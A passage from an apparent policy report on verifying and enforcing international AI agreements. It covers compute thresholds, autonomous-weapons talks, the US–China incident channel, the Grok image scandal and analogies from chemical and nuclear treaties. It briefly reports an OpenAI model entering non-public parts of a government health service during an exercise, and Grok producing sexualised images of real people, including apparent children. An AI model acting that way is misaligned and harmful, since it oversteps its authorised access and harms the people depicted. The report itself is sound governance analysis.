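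This draws negotiators towards compute thresholds. Governments that disagree about whether a model is deceptive can still agree on whether a count of operations exceeds 10^26. The survey uses a threshold as a stand-in for an ideal agreement, which it suggests might allow development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It describes that goal as difficult to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood, and covers it only briefly in an appendix.

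Even a measurable quantity can depend on judgement. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log all their computing in chip-hours and publish the share that goes into making AI more capable. In one example, a slowdown would cut this share from 66 to 20 percent. They think that auditors with extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. But they acknowledge that "capabilities" work is hard to define precisely. Research that makes a model follow instructions better, for instance, may make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a capability benefit, even if it also improved safety. That rule would cover the instruction-following research, but an auditor would still have to decide how much benefit is enough to matter.

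Thresholds defined by effects leave even more to judgement. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at the point where AI help doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had stated in a published document that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. No foreign inspector would have better access than Anthropic itself, so more access alone would not have removed the uncertainty.

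### Does 10^26 mark the danger?

California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which Anthropic supported as a starting point. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of those models set new performance benchmarks. An agreement that applied only above 10^26 would not have covered them, however well inspectors enforced it.

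Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. The overestimates also matter for verification, because developers can easily count their own training operations but usually keep the figure secret, and outsiders can guess badly.

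Compute may still matter despite the statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, calls the statement really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replies that it covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more, and that the effect on agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations. The threshold may have separated the most capable models from the rest for a while and then stopped doing so, although nobody broke or changed the rule.

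Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations instead, which would cover more models but be harder to verify. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 30,000 chips about 96 days. A run of 10^25 takes only 3,000 chips the same time, which is near the lower limit of what Baker and colleagues' scheme is meant to catch. Suppose also that inspectors cannot account for 6 percent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips. The 6,000 chips in that gap would need about 16 months to finish the larger run, but only seven weeks to finish the smaller one. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold has to fall to keep covering the same capabilities, until it is within the inspectors' margin of error.

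Developers have therefore looked for a measure closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to this proposal.

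Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149. The companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them are rough. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might create new risks.

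Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, their ability to escape monitoring, and AI's role in building its successors. These are closer to what people fear, but most require judgement. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company already offers to publish indicators of how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The Chinese and US governments would find it very hard to offer each other's inspectors similar access.

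### Would better verification make agreement unnecessary?

Baker and colleagues do not think verification can replace agreement on what to forbid. Even if inspectors prove that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given mark on a test, someone still has to show that the limit prevents the harm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concedes that secure hardware could prove that inspectors had tested the right model, but could not prove that the test measured what it was meant to measure.

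Better verification would still remove some disputes. In the hospital case, a reliable record of what ran on country A's chips could show whether its AI agent or a human intruder was responsible. It would not settle whether an employee's request for a security test made the entry permissible. For findings that remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe steps: asking for an explanation, investigating the suspicious site, using more intrusive methods, demanding that some data centres pause, and imposing partial penalties. Asking for an explanation after a false alarm does almost no harm, but a pause could be very expensive. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance on how much suspicion justifies a pause, which would turn part of their disagreement over the finding into disagreement over the response.

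A compute cap could make agreement on behaviours unnecessary if it were so low that no model below it could be dangerous. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a model had deceived anyone. But the cap would forbid many harmless models, and it would have to keep falling as training became more efficient. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time, so that governments can understand the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems spread.

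States would also have to want such a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that in nuclear arms control, both sides must be seriously open to an agreement before it makes sense to ask how to enforce it. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary is unlikely to be open to a very low compute cap, however easy it is to verify.

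## Negotiations and national enforcement since 2023

Since 2023, governments have been negotiating over AI in several forums, and national regulators have acted on their own against a few AI products. The oldest of these negotiations concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the group agrees on some principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous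 weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support is also growing for a rule that would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limit the rest, but states still disagree about which weapons to ban and which to limit.

They also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. A few states, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, want to keep the word "lethal", which is in the group's title. Most others want to drop it, because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it, and because the word might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. States also disagree about the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore want to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets, since a looser definition might include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom reply that selecting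 a target already includes identifying it, so the extra word could make the rules too narrow.

The talks have centred on the human role for years. Some states want "meaningful human control", which implies constant human decision-making, while others think the necessary involvement depends on the circumstances. The group's Dutch chair proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and by 2025 most states had endorsed the phrase, but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria and Pakistan consider such control an implicit requirement of the existing laws of war, whereas the United States considers it useful guidance on how to comply with them. This affects enforcement because, under the first view, other governments can accuse a state that uses a weapon without this control of breaking the law, whereas under the second they can object only that it ignored guidance.

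Bruun and colleagues attribute the disputes over definitions to states' vested interests in which weapons a future agreement would leave out. This fits the four states that want to keep "lethal", which all have advanced weapons programmes. But the United Kingdom has one too, and it wants the broader definition in the dispute over "identify". Some of the disagreement may therefore be honest, and careful drafting has eased some of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested stating that a weapon is not exempt merely because it doesn't kill, and even Israel and the United States initially supported the idea.

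The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, so the convention's Review Conference had to decide what to do next. It met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. According to the legal news site Jurist, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The proposal then weakened, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

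| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
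| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

The experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. However, Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding result.

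In the last hours, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Neither objection concerned "lethal", "identify" or the meaning of human control. Delegates also told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. If so, even a perfect definition of an autonomous weapon would not have saved the proposal. This account comes from Løvold, who favours a treaty, and it relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors because the meetings were closed.

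Jurist gives disagreement a larger role, describing the impasse as a fundamental legal dispute over whether the existing laws of war are adequate. Russia argues that they already govern autonomous weapons. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and most participating governments think the existing laws were not designed for automated targeting. But a state that thinks a treaty is unnecessary has little reason to stop others from negotiating one, since a protocol to the convention binds only the states that accept it. Russia could have let the talks begin and then declined to join the protocol. Blocking the talks makes more sense if a government expects a treaty to stigmatise weapons it wants to use. Russia has been fairly open about this interest, arguing in an earlier working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

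The consensus rule explains why the proposal failed in Geneva, but states could still negotiate a treaty through the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 most states still preferred the convention. One likely reason is that it includes the main military powers, whose weapons matter most and who would probably stay out of a treaty negotiated elsewhere. The majority therefore probably cannot get both a binding treaty and the participation of those powers.

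The disputes over definitions took up years of meetings and gave opponents of a treaty something to argue about. But in September 2025, 42 parties to the convention said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the experts' draft, although its definitions were still unsettled. They evidently thought they could settle these while negotiating. Military interest, combined with a rule that let one or two states act on it, therefore explains the result better than the disputes do.

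### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI and met in Geneva in May 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that the Geneva round made no meaningful progress. According to CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University, the planned second round did not go ahead after Trump returned to the White House.

Trump and Xi Jinping took up the idea again in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesman said afterwards that they had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI (The Standard), but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides did not formalise it at the time. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.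 China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington, both governments issued statements on 26 September saying they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a further dialogue in November. China called the talks an "AI Dialogue", while the White House called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

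Neither government had publicly said by 17 November what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side must do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could misread a technical failure as an attack. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, similarly argues that the countries cannot coordinate until they agree on what a "major risk" is and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. It also calls for deadlines, a list of information to share, and a way to deal with a side that fails to report.

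An incident in June 2026 shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, a rule covering only threats to national security might not have required an alert. A rule covering any unauthorised entry by an AI agent would have required one, but might also produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them.

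Disagreement over the rule is a more plausible obstacle here than in the talks on autonomous weapons. Both governments say they want the channel, it would do little to slow either country's AI industry, and it cannot operate properly without a definition. Loss of control was also one of the subjects on which American and Chinese documents overlapped least in 2024. But there is no proof that the two sides tried to agree on a threshold and failed. They may have agreed on one in private or not reached the subject. A person involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 that time had been very short in September and that the governments planned to deal with specifics in November.

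Unofficial talks suggest progress on definitions is possible. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai to discuss how to sort AI risks into tiers, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They used specific scenarios to better understand each other's terms for "loss of control". This was the thirteenth meeting in the series, whereas the official dialogue had met only once by then.

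It is unclear whether the official November round took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI security risks, but China's account of the meeting describes no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round by early December. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

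By the American account, the Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would require human involvement in every strike, but the second would apparently allow small strikes without it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

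Two days after the leaders met, the United States and Russia prevented the Geneva conference from starting negotiations on binding rules about human control of weapons. The United States risked little by endorsing the principle in Shenzhen, because nobody could hold it to a precise version. This fits Fearon's argument that states have little reason to bargain hard over a deal they do not expect anyone to enforce.

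Competition better explains why the two governments have gone no further than alerts and general principles. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI but also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. He can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still refuse to be bound by common rules. China says it takes AI safety seriously, but Lim and Kok report that it objects to measures that could stop it from catching up.

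This competition is hard to separate completely from disagreement over the hazard, because each government may regard the other's progress as part of the danger. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Even if both governments agreed on a definition of loss of control, Chinese officials could still see these restrictions as an attempt to hold back a rival, while American officials could defend them as a safety measure.

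Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that an alert system does not need strategic trust, only recognition that both countries are vulnerable. But a line of communication may go unused. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. With AI, a private company will often be the first to know about an incident, and a government cannot warn the other country until it learns of the incident itself. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considers the lack of private-sector involvement a weakness of the plan.

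### The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the United Nations

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to back them with robust enforcement, which goes much further than an alert system. It offers examples but leaves governments to choose the final list. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, and more than 70 organisations launched it in September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the UN General Assembly. By early December 2026, governments had agreed to nothing close to what it requests.

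The American response suggests that the choice of red lines was not the main problem. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That same week, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system for verification. The administration was willing to propose enforcement against one of the most widely accepted dangers, provided the United States led it.

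The UN has made more progress on discussion and scientific advice. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It also created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess evidence without prescribing policy. The panel could help to settle disagreements about the science. Neither body covers military AI or can penalise a government or company. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel had not proposed any red lines, so the American vote was not a rejection of a particular one.

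China's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked in November about a declaration on AI by the United States and nine other countries, a ministry spokeswoman replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles. This is partly a disagreement over the response, since it concerns who may set and enforce the rules. It also follows each country's interests, because every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where China has many partners among developing countries, whereas the United States can choose the members of a smaller group.

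Summit declarations show both agreement and disagreement among governments about AI. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of potentially catastrophic harm from AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations signed a broader statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

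At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding set of principles, and both the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. Such governments may well agree about the danger but still compete with each other. Later that month, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi AI summit's declaration, which was also voluntary but asked less of them on safety. The number of signatures therefore depends heavily on what a text requires, so it is a poor measure of whether countries agree about the hazard.

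### The Grok images and other national measures

A scandal that began in late December 2025 tested how governments respond when they largely agree on a rule and can all see it being broken. Users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people to show them in underwear or other revealing clothes. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

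Hardly any government defended the images Grok produced. Anyone with an X account could see them, so inspectors did not need access to xAI's models or data centres. Governments still acted separately, each under its own laws.

| Government | Measures in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| India | Ordered X to remove unlawful content and report back within 72 hours |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Temporarily blocked Grok |
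| United Kingdom | Opened an investigation into X under its online safety law |
| European Union | Ordered X to preserve documents about Grok, then opened an investigation |
| California | Opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing the images |

The company soon gave way on several points. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Five days later, it said it would stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The three Asian governments lifted their blocks by 1 February, after the company gave them assurances. It is hard to say how much of this was due to official pressure, since X also faced public outrage and calls for Apple and Google to remove its app. But the company responded fairly quickly even though countries acted separately.

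People who agreed that the images were wrong could still disagree about who was responsible for them. Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, which treated the problem as one of how people used AI. Regulators also held the company responsible for what its system would produce. Laws on images of adults differed between countries. X said it would block users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear where this was illegal, so people's protection depended partly on where the user lived.

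Governments disagreed more sharply about the response. When British ministers said they would support blocking X if the regulator considered it necessary, a senior official at the US State Department replied that nothing was off the table. The United States had already retaliated against European regulation of social media. In December 2025, the EU fined X €120 million for unrelated violations, and later that month Washington imposed visa bans on a former European commissioner and four campaigners whom it accused of promoting censorship. American federal law also prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, so the transatlantic dispute was mainly about whether, and how severely, foreign governments could penalise an American company.

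Agreement may not have been necessary for national enforcement either. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked access to ChatGPT there. Other European regulators could apply the same privacy law but did not do the same. OpenAI still added privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data, and restored the service within about a month. One regulator acting alone obtained changes almost as quickly as the many governments that objected to Grok, although the products and the demands were different.

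Italy had less influence over DeepSeek in January 2025. When its regulator asked what personal data the Chinese chatbot collected, the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The regulator then ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. These cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a company's need for market access matters more to enforcement than how many governments agree with the regulator.

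Regulators could act against Grok and ChatGPT because their developers offered them to the public. The developers could also change them after the first complaints. A market ban would do much less about a dangerous model that a company used only in its own laboratory or that people had already downloaded. It would also come too late if the first violation were catastrophic. A government would usually need help from the developer's home state to stop such a model abroad. In the Grok case, the United States shared the objection to the images but threatened to retaliate against an ally that might block the service.

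## Treaties enforced amid dispute over the hazard

Governments have enforced several older treaties while disagreeing about what the rules forbade or who had broken them. Chemical weapons, nuclear technology and food each have a permanent international body with an agreed way of making decisions, but AI does not.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states have joined it. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The Syrian government then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In the years that followed, Syria and its ally Russia denied that Syrian forces were behind a series of new attacks. The dispute was over who was responsible, and no government defended the use of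 nerve gas on civilians.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, could at first establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint UN and OPCW team to name those responsible. The team blamed Syrian forces for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard agent. In October 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, two days before the team reported on a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The report blamed Syria, partly because impurities in the sarin matched chemicals from Syria's old stockpile. The investigators had not visited the town because they considered it too dangerous, and Russia complained about this. But Russia had cast its veto before the report appeared, so the veto is hard to explain as a response to the report's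 evidence.

Countries that wanted the attackers identified then turned to the OPCW's conference of member states, where no country has a veto and a two-thirds majority of votes cast is enough. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers. A new OPCW team concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. The OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. A senior Chinese official called this decision "politically motivated" and the investigation flawed, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*.

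Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for election and hold office. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that this was the first suspension in the organisation's history. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*. Russia later complained to the Security Council that the suspension broke a long-standing practice of consensus, according to a United Nations summary. Requiring consensus would have let Syria's allies block the penalty.

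Disagreement over the finding therefore did not prevent enforcement, but the penalty was mild. The OPCW cannot expel a member, and Syria Direct pointed out that Russia and China would probably veto anything harsher in the Security Council.

The United States and its allies had not waited for these procedures. In April 2017, three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites a week after an attack on the town of Douma, just as OPCW fact-finders were arriving in Damascus. The OPCW did not conclude until January 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on Douma, killing 43 people. Two former inspectors disputed the evidence from Douma, and Russia publicised their objections. Neither operation had Syria's consent or the Security Council's authorisation,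 and neither was a response to an attack on the countries that carried it out.

The 2017 strike did not stop the chemical attacks. Reports of them became much rarer after the 2018 strikes, but by then Syrian forces had recaptured most of the rebel-held areas around Damascus and had less use for the weapons. The strikes may therefore explain only part of the decline.

Syria's official denials ended when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Three months later, the new government promised the OPCW that it would destroy whatever remained of Assad's chemical weapons. Syria's position changed with its government, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement was an excuse.

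Power also affected who faced penalties. In 2021, 45 countries formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. According to the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*, Russia gave no substantive answer. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a 2023 election but kept its vote in the conference. Syria's attacks killed far more people, so the cases are not equal, but Russia also had many more ways to retaliate.

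### Incapacitating chemicals

The same treaty has also faced a dispute over the rule itself. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian special forces filled the building with an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system, then stormed it. The aerosol killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*.

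Russia did not deny using a chemical. The convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and governments disagreed about what this exception covered. On a narrow reading, police may use only agents such as tear gas, whose effects wear off soon after exposure, while a broader reading also permits stronger drugs as long as the purpose is law enforcement.

The OPCW conference took 19 years to choose between these readings. In December 2021 it decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that aerosolised use of such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia and China voted against the decision. The American compliance report says the United States promoted it partly out of fear that Russia and Iran were developing these chemicals for offensive purposes.

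Russia's envoy objected that the decision contradicted the treaty and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He told TASS that about 10,000 substances could fit the description, many of them used in medicine and farming. The decision, OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), states that the treaty's prohibitions are not limited to listed chemicals. The treaty generally judges a toxic chemical by its purpose, so a hospital can keep an anaesthetic that an army may not spray. Compliance with a list would be easier to check, but chemists could get around the list by making a new compound. Drafters of AI red lines face a similar choice between a precise test and a broader rule that also covers new forms of the same danger.

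The majority could interpret the treaty but not amend it, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that the ten opponents may not feel bound by the decision. They include the country that carried out the only large-scale use so far.

The majorities were similar in the two cases, but Syria and Russia were in different positions. Syria accepted the rule, so it had to deny the facts, and investigators could prove it wrong. If a state disputes the rule itself, it can admit the facts and call its conduct lawful, and better evidence will not settle the matter. This supports Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's view that what a dispute is about matters more than whether there is one, although by their account this dispute was only about how the rule applied.

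### Iran's right to enrich uranium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. It also recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for members that keep to the ban. The treaty does not mention enrichment, which increases the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent and weapons need about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce both.

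Iran argues that the right to peaceful nuclear energy under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes uranium enrichment, and points out that other members without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Brazil, also enrich. American governments have generally answered that the treaty grants no specific right to enrich, and that a country with a record of secret nuclear work must first restore confidence. In AI terms, the two sides disagree over whether the rule limits a capability or only its use.

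The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In February 2006 its board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council over secret nuclear work, with Russia and China in favour. The Council imposed sanctions that December, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

In 2015, Iran reached a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. They did not settle whether Iran had a right to enrich, and stated that the deal set no precedent for the NPT. Instead they agreed on numbers:

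- Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years.
- It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, measured as the gas uranium hexafluoride, also for 15 years.
- It would use no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges to enrich uranium for 10 years.

The American government estimated that these limits would increase the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors could weigh uranium and count centrifuges without deciding what Iran intended to do with them. For AI, Stix and Maas recommended this kind of agreement, in which the parties accept a rule but not one another's reasons for it.

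The deal also had an unusual way of restoring penalties. If one of the parties reported serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Russia and China had therefore agreed in advance that they could not veto the return of sanctions, since a veto could only block the vote to keep them suspended.

The deal failed even though the IAEA was able to verify compliance. The agency had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits when President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. He objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles. Iran began exceeding them the next year and started enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021. In 2025, Britain, France and Germany used the deal's mechanism for restoring sanctions, and the old UN resolutions returned that September. Russia and China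 said this had no legal effect.

### The strikes on Iran and their legality

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its inspection obligations for failing to explain nuclear material at several undeclared sites. The finding did not establish that Iran was building a bomb, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said a few days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

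Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June by bombing the main nuclear sites. The board's vote probably did not cause Israel's attack, since Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations the previous November. The vote did not authorise an attack either, because the IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot approve the use of force.

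Israel said it was acting against an imminent and existential threat, and the United States said it was helping to defend Israel. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to occur, but few would extend it to a weapon that a country has not yet decided to build. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The United States and Iran were due to hold another round of talks on 15 June, which made it harder to argue that force was the only option left.

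Defenders of the strikes had two better arguments. The first was that the strikes were part of an existing war, since Iran had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in 2024 and supported armed groups fighting it. The second was that once a country has a bomb, it is too late to stop it. But the last direct exchange between Israel and Iran had ended months earlier, and the second argument would allow any state to attack a rival that might become dangerous. Most international lawyers who wrote about the strikes considered them unlawful. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but in 2025 the United States was one of the attackers and could veto any condemnation.

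The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026). By June 2026, after further attacks that year, the nuclear weapons analyst David Albright judged that American and Israeli strikes had effectively destroyed the centrifuge programme. He estimated that Iran would now need at least a year to build a weapon, rather than months (FDD Action's *Navigating the U.S.-Iran MOU*, 2026). The 2015 deal was meant to secure a similar margin, although the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing. Under the deal, however, inspectors could check each month whether the margin was shrinking.

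Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but its inspectors have been unable to check it since June 2025.

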